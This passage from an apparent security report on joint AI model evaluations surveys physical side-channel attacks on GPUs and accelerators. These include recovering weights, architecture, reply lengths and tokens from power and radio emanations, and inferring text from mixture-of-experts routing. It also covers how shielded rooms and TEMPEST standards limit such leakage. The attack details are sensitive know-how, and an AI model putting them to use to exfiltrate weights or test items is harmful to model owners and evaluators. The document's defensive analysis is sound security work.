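HD is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between two values. *Kraken* gives two averages for the number of traces this method needs, 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. The chip also uses the same weight at other moments, and combining several of those moments strengthened the signal further. In the best case, which combined three, the correct value for one weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

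The researchers also controlled the inputs. They set three of every four to zero so that each result depended on a single weight, and they expected to need more traces otherwise. An attacker can't do this with a language model, for reasons that are important in the far-field test.

Joint custody rules out both attacks in their published form. But guards would not notice a probe that the server's supplier had built in before delivery, so finding one requires hardware inspection.

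### Trying it from a metre away

*Kraken* also includes a far-field test that much better matches a hostile host's position. The target was an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion weights. The antenna stood 100 cm from the chip, with glass in between. The receiver was tuned to 2,565 MHz, the card's normal boost clock frequency, and recorded a band 2 MHz wide. Such a band can't capture changes that take much less than half a microsecond. The chip's clock ticks more than a thousand times in half a microsecond, so every reading blends a great many calculations.

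The researchers recorded each of 4,000 inputs 500 times, making 2 million traces. Averaging 500 recordings improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 27 dB. They then looked for one weight in each of three matrices in the first layer's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others.

The tensor core adds eight products before it writes the result to a register, so each result depends on eight weights. The researchers assumed they already knew seven and searched only for the eighth. The weights in that layer are all between -1 and 1, which left 5,106 possible values in the model's 16-bit format. The true values ranked 0, 4 and 11.

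These results are good evidence that information about weights reaches an antenna a metre away, because blind guessing would put the true value at a rank of about 2,550 on average. Rank 0 is a correct recovery, while rank 11 means that 11 wrong candidates scored at least as well as the true one. *Kraken* presents the three results as examples and gives no success rate for a larger sample of weights. Distance also had a clear effect, since a million traces from 25 cm without the glass gave better results than 2 million from 100 cm with it.

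Assuming that seven of the eight weights are known removes the hardest part of the problem. Guessing all eight together would mean searching 128 bits' worth of combinations, which is infeasible. If the eavesdropper could instead hold seven inputs constant while changing the eighth, the combined contribution of those seven would be a single unknown 32-bit number. Searching for that number and the eighth weight, which has 5,106 candidates, would cover about 44 bits, or 18 trillion combinations. A well-equipped attacker could do that for a limited number of weights.

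But an attacker can't hold seven inputs constant in a language model. The embedding layer converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, which are the inputs to the first matrices, so changing the token changes all eight inputs together. Horvath and colleagues conclude that attacks with chosen inputs will not work on language models, and that an eavesdropper would have to pick up the individual multiplications inside the tensor cores. They describe exploiting the far-field leak as "not yet practical". They also expect metal shielding to solve the far-field problem, which is plausible at 2.5 GHz, but they did not test it.

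### Why the architecture leaks more easily

An eavesdropper can recover the architecture without detecting single bit flips, because each type of layer makes the GPU compute and fetch data in its own pattern, and a layer can last for milliseconds. A sensor that took 47,000 samples a second was enough to do this, while the attack in *BarraCUDA* needed at least 5 billion samples a second to detect any leakage of weights.

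In the 2022 study *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a three-dollar sensor within millimetres of a graphics card's power cable and recorded the magnetic field while the card processed one batch of inputs. A classifier trained on other networks correctly identified the type of operation in 96.8% of the signal samples. For 40 of 64 test networks, it recovered the full sequence of operations without error. The researchers needed to know the size of the inputs but not their values.

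Maia and colleagues also found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the data's values. This is reassuring for a weight owner, because a Faraday cage does not block slow magnetic fields. A more sensitive instrument might still detect some effect of the values. The researchers state that the field falls with the square of the distance, so moving the sensor from 5 mm to one metre would weaken it by a factor of 40,000, or 92 dB. However, a rack's field would probably be stronger at the source than a single card's.

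In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, also from 2022, Liang, Zhan and colleagues used radio waves to record an RTX 2080 card from farther away, at two metres, both in the open and through a 16 cm drywall partition. They tuned to the clock of the card's memory, whose radio signal varies in strength as the chip reads and writes data. Manufacturers vary the frequency of such clocks to spread out the interference, so the researchers first had to undo the variation. They could then pick out the main layers of two standard image networks by eye, although short layers looked alike. They called the work preliminary and said their method could not steal the model's parameters.

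*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, reports the strongest results. Their system, ModelSpy, uses an antenna and receiver small enough to hide in a backpack, and it needed an average of 0.12 seconds of signal per network. They tested it on five consumer cards from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series, with 260 networks it had not seen in training. From one metre away, it labelled 97.6% of the signal with the right layer type and correctly identified 94.0% of the layers' settings, such as their sizes.

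Accuracy fell slowly with distance at first, then steeply. In tests on one card, ModelSpy labelled 86.7% of the signal with the correct layer at five metres and got 81.7% of the settings right. At seven metres, layer accuracy was 42.3%. Ordinary walls made very little difference. With the receiver in the next room, behind wood, concrete or glass, layer accuracy was at least 96.0%, compared with 97.1% in a clear line of sight. A preliminary test with a dish antenna worked from more than ten metres.

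These percentages make the recovered architectures look more complete than they were. They are calculated over moments in the recording, so layers that run longer count for more, and missing a short one barely lowers the score. ModelSpy also counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct each list of layers. On average, the number was 14% of the list's length, or about 14 corrections for a list of 100 layers. For ResNet-101, a deep image network, it was 20%.

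ModelSpy relies on profiling, so the researchers first trained it on internal memory activity from 2,300 networks, which a script could collect automatically, and then on radio recordings of another 260. It still worked fairly well when trained on one card and tested on another from the same product generation, with average layer accuracy of 91.6% for the 30 series and 85.5% for the 40 series. Across generations, accuracy averaged 70.5%.

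None of these systems recovered the architecture of a large language model spread over many chips. ModelSpy did well on variants of BERT, an older and much smaller language model. For Llama and ChatGPT, the researchers show recordings in which the layers appear as a repeating pattern, but they report no accuracy figures. They leave models that run on several GPUs to future work and suggest using several antennas to separate the chips' signals.

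Still, a weight owner that wants to keep its architecture secret should assume that an unshielded room would leak it. Most language models repeat one type of layer many times, so a few dozen numbers may describe the whole design, and these could fit in a few hundred bits. The leakage limit for the architecture should therefore be closer to the one for test items than to the one for weights. An eavesdropper also needs the architecture before he can start on the weights, since *BarraCUDA* assumes that he already has it.

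### From a small board to a frontier model

A frontier model is far larger than these targets. A model with 70 billion weights has about 7 million times as many as the larger of the two *BarraCUDA* recoveries. *BarraCUDA* contrasts a network's many parameters with the short keys that eavesdroppers usually seek in encryption devices. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) draws the same contrast in its title, and in its subtitle calls extracting weights by power analysis "harder than you think".

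Even for a large model, the amount of data to record is manageable. One pass through the model uses most or all of its weights, so the same set of traces can in principle be used to recover every weight. A receiver taking 5 billion one-byte samples a second would fill about 430 terabytes in 24 hours, which a state could easily store. The calculation afterwards is the larger obstacle. At six minutes per weight, recovering 70 billion weights would take one consumer graphics card about 800,000 years, or 100,000 such cards about eight years. Better software would shorten that, and the eavesdropper can keep working long after the evaluation has ended. Weight owners should therefore assume that the computing time would delay an eavesdropper but might not stop one.

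The thief might not need every weight exactly, since a noisy copy could have some value after retraining. But the 7-gigabit estimate for a compressed model assumes that the person compressing it has the original and chooses which information to keep. A passive eavesdropper gets only what leaks, so he would probably need to collect considerably more.

Batching, in which a server processes many items together, can both hinder and help an eavesdropper. In *BarraCUDA*, raising the batch from one input to 16 increased the number of traces needed from 300,000 to 500,000. The increase was small because the little chip processed most of the extra work later rather than at the same moment. A large accelerator does more of it at once, which adds noise. But every item in the batch is processed with the same weights, so an eavesdropper who knows all the items can add up their predicted flips, as *Kraken*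 did with 16 inputs. Batching therefore protects the weights much better against someone who doesn't know the inputs than against someone who does.

Running the model on many chips should help the weight owner more. Suppose a rack has eight accelerators with 100 streaming multiprocessors each, all producing equally strong signals at the antenna. If only one of the 800 is handling the targeted weight and the rest are unpredictable, the eavesdropper needs about 800 times as many traces. For large GPUs, *BarraCUDA* proposes scanning each multiprocessor and using several probes in parallel, but joint custody prevents that. Antennas outside the room can't replace the probes because the wavelength at 2,565 MHz is about 12 cm, too long for distant antennas to separate the parts of a chip 2.5 cm across, although they might tell one server from another.

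Distance and shielding further increase the number of traces required. If receiver noise is the main limit, every 10 dB of signal loss multiplies that number by ten. *Kraken* used 2 million traces at one metre. At ten metres in the open, the same test would need about 200 million. Behind a wall with 60 dB of shielding at that frequency, it would need about 2 trillion even at one metre, and a model making 1,000 passes a second would take more than 60 years to produce them. This is a rough extrapolation from three weights on one card, and a state's receiver may be much better than the one in the experiment, but it suggests that good radio shielding would prevent this kind of attack from succeeding during a day-long evaluation.

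Correlation analysis requires known inputs, and in a joint evaluation the test owner wrote the inputs, which would make eavesdropping easier. This is an inference, since none of these experiments simulated a joint evaluation. A neutral host without access to the test items could obtain them by working with the test owner. The weight owner isn't allowed to read the items, so it can't check whether some are there mainly to help an eavesdropper.

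The usefulness of this knowledge depends on how much of the model's work the test owner can follow. Suppose the model reads 1,000 items once each and writes a 1,000-token reply to each. It makes one pass to read each item and roughly one for each token it writes, so it makes about a million passes if it handles the items one at a time. The test owner knows the full input for only the 1,000 reading passes. If the agreement lets the test owner see the replies, even months later, it can use its recordings of the other passes too. Releasing only the score therefore protects the weights as well as the content of the replies. The test owner might still recover some of the replies from the emanations, since *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) investigates recovering output tokens from electromagnetic leakage.

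A completely secret model has another defence that Llama lacked. The numbers entering its first matrices come from its embedding layer, which is part of the secret weights. The test owner knows the words in each item but not these numbers, so it can't predict the bit flips without first finding the embeddings.

A fine-tuning adapter for a public model has no such defence, because anyone can look up the embeddings. It is also small. Recovering the 3 million numbers in an ordinary adapter, at six minutes each, would take one consumer card about 34 years, or 1,000 cards less than two weeks. *Kraken* identifies adapters as the realistic target for this reason. The eavesdropper would still face three obstacles: distance, noise from other chips and a shortage of traces. Shielding can strengthen only the first. A weight owner whose secret is an adapter should therefore insist on tested radio shielding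 even for a short evaluation, and should keep the replies from the test owner.

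## Judging whether leakage exposes the test items

A weight owner that hosts the evaluation can record the rack's leakage while the rack processes the test owner's items. The host could probably learn the length of each reply, because it is detectable in radio waves some distance from the chip. Learning the words is much harder. Researchers have recovered individual words from emanations, but only with a probe against the processor of a small hobbyist computer. Others have rebuilt whole passages from the internal routing of certain models, but they read the routing with software inside the machine.

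### How a model handles an item

In the first pass, called prefill, a model processes all of an item's tokens together, stores the intermediate results and produces the first token of its reply. Each later pass, called decoding, produces one more token and takes the previous token as part of its input.

*The Cost of Context* (2026) explains that prefill keeps a GPU's arithmetic circuits fully busy, whereas in decoding the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights and stored results from memory. Prefill therefore draws more power. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a paper on planning data-centre power, puts prefill at 80–90% of a GPU's rated power and decoding at 40–60%. *AIMeter* (2025) recorded peak power nearly 90 watts higher in prefill than in decoding on an Nvidia A800 server card.

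An eavesdropper could therefore estimate an item's length from the duration of prefill, and the reply's length from the number of decoding passes. To learn the words, the eavesdropper has to examine the leakage within a pass. The best places to look are the final calculation, which selects the token, and, in some models, the step that chooses which parts of the network to use.

### Counting tokens from outside

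In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues recorded the radio emissions of an RTX 4090 graphics card while it generated one to five tokens. Each pass through the model was clearly visible in the recordings, even though the card was processing 32 inputs at once. The first pass took longer than the others, as expected if it covers the whole prompt. The antenna in their experiments was 25 cm or a metre from the chip.

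Supply current gives a coarser version of the same count. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that a GPU's energy use rose almost linearly with the number of output tokens (R² = 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). Prefill used a negligible share of the energy, even when the prompt grew from 16 to 2,048 tokens. An observer can therefore infer the length of the reply from energy use, but can learn little about the length of the item. The card's own power sensor took these readings ten times a second, and a meter on the building's feed would get a smoother signal.

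Programs that share a GPU with the model can detect the same pattern. *SparLeak* (2026) describes a short, dense burst of activity followed by nearly regular beats, one per token. *PAGE404* (2026) estimated the lengths of prompts and replies from delays in moving memory pages, for a small model that handled one prompt at a time. Joint custody should keep such programs off the rack, but the timing they rely on also appears in the emanations.

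If each decoding pass takes 20 milliseconds and the host's meter takes ten readings a second, the host can measure a reply's length to within about five tokens. For replies of up to 2,000 tokens, it can distinguish 400 lengths, which is 8.6 bits per item and 8,600 bits for a test of 1,000 items. That is nearly ten times the 900-bit limit in the earlier example, yet nobody could rebuild an item from 8.6 bits. The test owner must either hide the lengths or set a separate limit for them.

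The same ceiling applies to deliberate signalling. A weight owner could in principle train its model to vary reply length with an item's subject, and inspecting the servers would not reveal this. But a model that answers each item once could send at most 8.6 bits about that item to this meter, or 11 bits to a receiver that counted every token.

### Reading words from the final projection

At the end of each pass, the model has a list of numbers called the hidden state, which sums up the text so far. It multiplies this list by a large matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary:

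z = W · h

Here h is the hidden state, W is the matrix, and z is the list of scores from which the model picks its next token. In Llama 3.2 1B, h has 2,048 numbers and W has 128,256 rows, so the chip uses each number in h 128,256 times per token. This repetition makes the calculation a good target because a single trace contains a lot of activity that depends on the same 2,048 numbers.

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues attacked this step in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*. They ran the model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a bank-card-sized computer, and held a small magnetic probe against the underside of the board, directly behind the processor. They fixed the processor's clock at 1.5 GHz. At that speed, the final projection lasted 22.5 milliseconds and gave about 11 million samples per trace.

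The prompts told the model to say "hello" and then one keyword, such as a disease. The dataset contained 120,750 traces for 50 keywords, with 70% used to train a recogniser and the rest to tune and test it. The recogniser was an image-recognition network that worked on spectrograms, which are pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time. It picked the right keyword 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Networks that worked on the raw traces scored only 5–7%.

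A recogniser of this kind can only choose among words it was trained on. To get round this, the researchers trained a second network to estimate the hidden state, then multiplied the estimate by the model's public matrix to rank all 128,256 tokens. The true token came first in 94.3% of the test traces. However, every word tested was also in the network's training data, so the result does not show that the method can recover new words. The table shows how many traces each method needed.

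| Training traces per word | Correct among 50 keywords | Correct among 128,256 tokens, for the same 50 keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| 2,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

The researchers then tried 25 words left out of the training. At first the true token had a median rank of 1,327, because the network was mostly learning what the hidden states for different words have in common. Subtracting the average hidden state lowered the median rank to 443, and training the network to rank the whole vocabulary lowered it to 54. In this best version, the true token was among the first 100 in 67% of cases and among the first five in 0.0%. The network had earlier wrongly ranked common words like "I" and "the" highest, but it now gave "doctor" and "patient" when the word was "clinic".

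An eavesdropper could try to narrow such a shortlist by using a language model to pick the candidate that best fits the sentence. This may not be enough to identify the token, even though a shortlist of 100 from 128,256 supplies about ten bits and English text carries only about three bits per token for a good language model, because the information from the shortlist and the sentence overlaps. Candidates such as "doctor", "patient" and "clinic" are close in meaning, and the surrounding sentence may not settle which is right. The paper does not test combining a shortlist with a language model.

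A determined eavesdropper could instead train a recogniser on the entire vocabulary. At 500 traces per token, that would take 64 million traces. If each trace took a second, collecting them would take two years on one board or about a week on 100. The recogniser would then need only one trace of each token from the target, so running each test item only once does not protect it against profiling.

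Alhalawani and colleagues also tried to recover the prompt. They ran about 2.7 million prompts through the public model in software and trained another network to rebuild each prompt from its hidden state. Given a hidden state estimated from a trace, this network produced a prompt containing the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. When the keyword was "coping", it rebuilt an instruction to write "hello coping" once, but when the keyword was "sadness", it produced "hello sleep".

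This result is weaker evidence about test items than it appears from the percentage. The prompts in the test all had the same form, and the keyword was also the next word the model would generate, so the network may have recovered it from the reply rather than from the prompt. A short instruction is also much easier to reconstruct than a 150-token exam question. Leaked replies are still a risk to the test owner, because models that reason at length often restate the question before answering.

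The set-up also made the attack easier. A hardware signal marked the start of each projection, although the researchers expect an attacker could find the start by matching patterns. The training and test traces came from one set of recordings, whereas a real eavesdropper would train on one machine and listen to another. The researchers did not test GPUs, whose faster clocks and parallel circuits may make the attack harder. They suggest, but did not test, three defences: shielding, randomising the order of the multiplications, and masking, which hides values by combining them with random numbers.

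Most of the information lay below 150 MHz, a tenth of the processor's clock frequency, so a shield that works well at the clock frequency could still let it through.

### Rebuilding text from expert selections

A dense model performs the same operations on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This design saves computation, and many large models use it, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. But it also means that the text determines which parts of the hardware are active.

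Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, showed how much this reveals. During prefill, the system groups the tokens by expert, so an observer sees only each expert's load, the number of tokens it receives:

Lᵢ = Σₜ Sᵢ,ₜ

An expert's load is the number of tokens the router sends to it. The loads don't reveal the order of the words in a query, but they depend on its subject. A classifier was trained on the loads from synthetic health queries about 116 illnesses. On a DeepSeek model with 64 experts per layer, it identified the illness in 56.5% of short free-form queries and 99.9% of short queries that followed a known template, compared with 0.86% for guessing. On a model with only four experts, it identified the illness in 9.5% of the free-form queries.

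During decoding, an observer can see which experts handle each token. Researchers used these selections to recover over 90% of the words in the model's replies. When they trained on one subject and tested on another, such as finance and medicine, they recovered between 68% and 86%.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, got similar accuracy on general web text, but they recovered the input rather than the reply. They used gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and sends each token to four of the 32 experts in each layer. A simple network given the expert selections for one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens, and a network given the selections for 32 tokens together identified 91.2% after training on 100 million tokens.

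The selections reveal so much because there are far more possible combinations of experts than tokens. Four experts can be chosen from 32 in 35,960 ways, which is about 15 bits per layer and 363 bits over 24 layers. The choices are far from random, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that they carry at most 206 bits per token. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary takes fewer than 18 bits, so an eavesdropper might miss many of the selections and still recover the text. When the researchers replaced some of the selections with random ones, accuracy fell, but not to zero. They did not test texts much longer than 32 tokens or an eavesdropper who could see only some of the layers.

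Neither team measured a physical signal. Nuriyev and Kulp logged the expert selections in software. Ding and colleagues did the same for their main results, then repeated two of the attacks with a spy program on the same machine. On a CPU, the program timed how quickly it could reload each expert from memory. On a GPU, it read a performance counter and probed the cache that stores memory addresses. It recovered 92.8% of the reply's tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. When three other programs competed for the GPU, the share of experts it identified correctly fell from 94.3% to 68.3%.

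Identifying the active experts would be harder with an antenna than with the spy program, which could distinguish them by their memory addresses. An antenna doesn't receive those addresses, and the experts in a layer draw about the same power because they are usually the same size and perform the same operations. But Nuriyev and Kulp point out that large models often spread their experts over many machines. In that case, an eavesdropper may only need to know which GPU is busy to identify the expert. Using many chips could therefore make the test items easier to recover when the model is a mixture of experts, even though it makes the weights harder to recover.

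### From one text on one chip to a rack

A rack finishes the final projection much faster than a Raspberry Pi. A 70-billion-weight model with 8,192 numbers in its hidden state and the same vocabulary as Llama 3.2 would have a projection matrix of about a gigabyte at one byte per weight. Eight accelerators that each fetch three terabytes a second would read it in about 44 microseconds, some 500 times faster than the Raspberry Pi handled its smaller matrix. In that time, a receiver with a 2 MHz band, like the one in *Kraken*, would get only about 90 independent readings, far too few to work out the 8,192 numbers in the hidden state, though perhaps enough to tell a few likely words apart. A receiver with a 1 GHz band would get about 44,000 readings.

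Batching makes the test items even harder to recover. If the rack handles 64 items together, it multiplies 64 hidden states by the matrix at once, and each reading blends 64 unrelated tokens. The eavesdropper also gets only one recording of each pass, so he can't average many recordings to overcome the shielding, as he might to recover the weights.

There is some evidence that information about the input reaches a distant antenna. *Kraken* found clear differences between the radio emissions for a fixed input and for random ones. However, the test used 50,000 traces, and Horvath and colleagues strengthened the signal by filling all 32 places in the batch with the same input, whereas a real batch would hold different items. Reading an item word for word through a wall therefore looks well beyond any published result, although a host with a sensor hidden inside the rack would be much closer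 to the conditions of the Raspberry Pi experiment.

Batching also makes expert selections harder to infer. If each pass processes 64 tokens, one from each of 64 texts, and each token uses four of 32 experts, each expert receives eight tokens on average and is almost never idle. An eavesdropper would have to estimate how many tokens each expert received, and even a perfect estimate would combine all 64 texts. These pooled counts can still reveal a subject if the texts share one. In *CipherGenome* (2026), which studied a DNA model rather than a language model, a classifier used only the number of tokens each expert received over a 1,024-token sequence. It identified which of 16 groups of organisms the sequence came from 54.9% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing. A test owner that batches items by subject could similarly expose the subject.

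Moving to a rack obscures lengths the least. *From Servers to Sites* found that when a server adds new requests as old ones finish, GPU power closely follows the number of requests in progress. A host could see each item start and end when only a few are running, but would struggle to match the starts to the ends with hundreds running.

Profiling needs a copy of the model, and all the researchers trained their recognisers on public models. We can infer that keeping a model secret stops most outsiders from doing the same, but not the rival that owns the weights. That rival could load its model onto identical servers and train a recogniser on thousands of items that resemble the real ones. In *MoEcho*, collecting the data took about an hour for recognising prompts and 193 hours for reconstructing replies. We can also infer that a neutral host could not train such a recogniser unless it worked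 with the weight owner or the model was a public one with a secret adapter.

### How much harm each kind of leak does

None of these sources measured how a leak affects later tests, so the comparison in the table is inference. The number of bits for a full item ranges from the size of its rewritten form to the size of its uncompressed text, and the number for a topic is based on a choice among 116 topics.

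| What leaks about an item | Bits | Closest evidence | What the weight owner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90 to 2,550 | Probe on a Raspberry Pi, or software inside the machine | It can train its model on the answer |
| Topic | About 7 | Software inside the machine | It can train its model on the subject, and learns what the test owner worries about |
| Length of the reply | Up to about 11 | Radio waves from a graphics card | It can guess the type of task, and perhaps the result |

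Leaking the full text of an item compromises that item most, but usually leaves the rest of the test intact. If ten of 1,000 items leak, training on them can raise a later score by at most one percentage point, unless they also help the model with similar items. A leak of topics can affect the whole test. If a weight owner learned that 300 items concerned one kind of cyberattack, it could train its model to refuse questions about it, and the test would then overstate the model's safety on neighbouring subjects. Between governments, the list of topics may itself be secret, because it shows which dangers the other side takes seriously. A leak of topics does much less harm if the test owner has already published its categories.

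Output length can reveal more than expected about a model's task and answers. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used only the number of output tokens to identify the language a model was translating into, with over 75% precision, and the category it chose in text-sorting tasks, with over 70% precision. In a safety test, a refusal is usually shorter than a full answer, so a host that counts tokens could estimate how often the model refused and might guess the pass or fail verdict early.

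Leaked lengths are most dangerous if the items come from a public pool. The weight owner can run every question through its own copy of the model and record the length of each reply. With a million candidates and 400 distinguishable lengths, measuring one reply's length leaves about 2,500 on average. If the host can also measure the item's length to the exact token, and item lengths span a range of 100 tokens, about 25 remain. This works only if the model gives much the same reply each time. Real lengths also cluster, which leaves more candidates. Even so, a test owner that uses public questions should assume that a patient host could identify some of them from lengths alone.

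## Shielding the room

One millimetre of steel absorbs practically all of a gigahertz radio signal. A shielded room still leaks, because it needs openings for a door, power and cooling, and because low-frequency magnetic fields pass through the metal itself. The parties therefore learn more about how well a room shields by testing its openings and its low-frequency performance than by measuring the thickness of its walls.

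### How a metal wall weakens a signal

Part of a radio wave reflects off the surface of a metal wall, and the metal absorbs much of the rest as heat. In decibels the two losses add up:

SE = R + A

SE is the shielding effectiveness, R the reflection loss and A the absorption loss. Absorption depends on the skin depth δ, the distance over which the field inside the metal falls to 37% of its strength:

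δ = √(ρ / (π · f · μ))

A = 8.69 · t / δ

Here ρ is the metal's resistivity, f the frequency, t the wall's thickness and μ the metal's permeability, which measures how strongly it concentrates a magnetic field. Each skin depth of metal absorbs about 8.7 dB. The skin depth shrinks as the frequency rises, so a sheet that is an excellent barrier at high frequencies can be a very poor one at low frequencies.

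| Frequency | Skin depth in copper | Absorption in 1 mm of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz (mains) | 9.3 mm | 0.9 dB |
| 2 kHz | 1.5 mm | 6 dB |
| 20 kHz | 0.47 mm | 19 dB |
| 1 MHz | 0.066 mm | 130 dB |
| 1 GHz | 0.002 mm | over 4,000 dB |

Steel gives similar results at high frequencies. MIRI's survey puts the skin depth of mild steel at 800 MHz at about 7 micrometres. A 1 mm sheet is therefore about 140 skin depths thick and absorbs over 1,200 dB, which leaves a signal too weak for any receiver to detect.

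Reflection depends on how much the ratio of electric to magnetic field differs between the air and the metal. For radio waves in the far field, the ratio is 377 ohms in air and about 0.01 ohms in copper at 1 GHz, so reflection weakens the signal by another 78 dB. Close to a coil or a loop of current, the field is mostly magnetic and the ratio in air is much lower, so the metal reflects less. An unbroken sheet of 1 mm copper would weaken the 50 Hz field of a coil one metre away by about 21 dB, almost all of it through reflection. The loss would be smaller if the coil were closer.

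That is why *ODINI* and MagWhisper could send data out of Faraday cages. MIRI cites 2019 measurements by Guo and Sun in which the field passing through 1 cm of copper stayed almost constant up to 200 Hz and vanished by 100 kHz. It also cites purpose-built coils that sent 100 bits a second through 1 mm of aluminium at 2 kHz.

Thick steel helps because its permeability is 200 times that of copper. This gives it a skin depth of about 2 mm at 50 Hz, so a 6 mm plate absorbs roughly 25 dB. Distance usually helps more. The field of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance, so moving the sensor from one metre to ten weakens the signal by 60 dB. The field of a long cable falls more slowly. A test owner worried about magnetic leakage should therefore prevent the host from reaching the floor, ceiling and walls within several metres of the rack.

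### Doors, cables, pipes and air

A hairline gap can leak badly, because the leakage depends mainly on the gap's length. For a slit shorter than half a wavelength, engineers use this rule of thumb, where λ is the wavelength and l the slit's length:

SE ≈ 20 · log₁₀(λ / 2l)

Horvath and colleagues recorded their graphics card at 2,565 MHz, where the wavelength is 11.7 cm. At that frequency, a slit 5.8 cm long in a door seam gives no protection, and one 5.8 mm long gives only 20 dB. For 60 dB, the longest gap would have to be under 0.06 mm. These figures leave out the benefit of the overlap between door and frame, but they show why makers line shielded doors with rows of springy metal fingers that touch the frame all the way round. The fingers bend, wear and collect dirt. Under joint custody, the guards can reduce the wear by keeping the door shut throughout the evaluation.

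Air can pass through a honeycomb, a panel of narrow metal tubes. A tube carries radio waves only above its cutoff frequency, and below that the field dies away along its length. For a round hole of diameter d and length L, with c the speed of light:

f_c = 1.841 · c / (π · d)

A = 32 · (L / d) · √(1 − (f / f_c)²)

A hole 5 mm wide and 25 mm deep has a cutoff frequency of about 35 GHz. Well below that frequency, the hole attenuates a signal by about 160 dB. At 10 GHz, the attenuation is still 153 dB.

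A real vent has thousands of holes. An Nvidia server with eight accelerators can draw about 10 kW. If the cooling air warms by 15°C, fans have to move about 0.55 cubic metres a second to remove that heat. A vent of 8,000 holes, with an area of roughly 0.2 square metres, would pass that much air at 3.5 metres a second. In the worst case, the fields from all the holes arrive in phase at the eavesdropper's antenna, which reduces the shielding by 20 · log₁₀(8,000), or 78 dB, to 82 dB. Making the holes 35 mm deep adds 64 dB, but the fans then have to push harder.

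The honeycomb works only while its holes contain nothing but air. A wire through a hole turns the hole into a coaxial line, which has no cutoff and carries signals of any frequency. An optical fibre can pass safely through a narrow metal tube if it has no metal armour or strengthening wire. Water lowers the cutoff to about a ninth, so a water-filled pipe 25 mm wide starts to carry radio waves at about 0.8 GHz instead of 7 GHz. The builder has to join a metal pipe to the shield all the way round, or the pipe's outer surface will carry current through the wall. Power cables have to pass through filters.

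*Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Demountable Type* (2011), a guide specification from NAVFAC, the US Navy's construction command, provides for waveguide-type air vents and a service entrance plate. Bringing all the services through one plate also lets guards watch a single panel.

### What the standards make public

A buyer can read how to build and measure a shield, but not how much leakage a government considers safe.

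The most demanding public document is the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (NSA 94-106, 1994), which the agency released after a freedom-of-information appeal. It requires the shield to keep its rated attenuation for at least five years without anyone retightening the bolts. Bolted seams must fasten from the inside. The shield may touch the building's structure only through a single ground connection, and with that connection removed, the resistance between the shield and the structure must be at least 10 megaohms. A second contact would give currents on the shield another path into the building. The lowest attenuation measured at any point counts as the rating of the whole enclosure, which is appropriate because the room leaks at its openings.

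According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, rooms that meet NSA 94-106 provide 100 dB of attenuation up to 10 GHz. The specification also covers magnetic fields, but NSA requires measurements at only four frequencies, the lowest being 1 kHz, so a room can pass while giving little protection against fields below that frequency.

IEEE 299, a standard that equipment makers often quote, describes how to measure an enclosure's shielding but sets no minimum. "Tested to IEEE 299" therefore doesn't tell a buyer how well an enclosure shields unless the maker also gives the result and the frequencies tested.

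ICD 705 is the US directive for SCIFs, the rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material, and its technical specifications are public. In Compliance Magazine describes the radio shielding in these rooms as foil between layers of drywall, with strips 6 to 8 inches wide turned in at the floor and ceiling. This shields less well than the six-sided metal box required by NSA 94-106, and often relies on the distance to the edge of the guarded site instead. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* adds that the government's TEMPEST specialist may require shielded floors and ceilings, filters and radio-tight doors after assessing a site, but even these may not bring the room up to NSA 94-106. A host that offers "a SCIF" may therefore provide only modest radio shielding.

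NATO's limits on leakage from equipment depend on where the equipment will be installed. In public descriptions of SDIP-27, its test standard for equipment, Level A assumes an eavesdropper about a metre away, Level B one at 20 metres and Level C one at 100 metres. Interelectronix's *Shielding Standards*, a vendor's guide, explains that engineers measure how much a building attenuates signals and assign each room to Zone 0, 1, 2 or 3, which determines the test its equipment must pass. Ordinary equipment may need no further protection in Zone 3, inside a wide security perimeter, according to another vendor's page, *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards*. AI servers are commercial machines not designed to meet these levels, so the room and its perimeter would have to provide the protection the servers lack.

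Red/black separation keeps equipment and cables that carry readable secrets (red) apart from those that carry only encrypted or harmless signals (black), so that a black cable can't pick up a red signal and take it out of the building. NSTISS's *Red/Black Installation Guidance* (1995), from a US government security committee, is another document the NSA released on appeal. In an evaluation room, the whole rack is red. The camera cables, door alarm, lights and fire sensors are black, and each could carry the rack's signals past the shield.

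NATO classifies its emission limits, which are set out in SDIP-27, and the NSA has released its laboratory standard, TEMPEST/1-92, only in redacted form. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, marks its installation and test standards CONFIDENTIAL and supplies them only to authorised staff. Two rival governments could hardly show each other such standards, so they would need to agree on emission limits of their own. Bits are a suitable unit for those limits because neither side has to disclose what it knows about the other's emissions.

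### What the new AI security standards add

Shielding is uncommon in commercial data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely recommend adequate controls on emanations outside classified sites.

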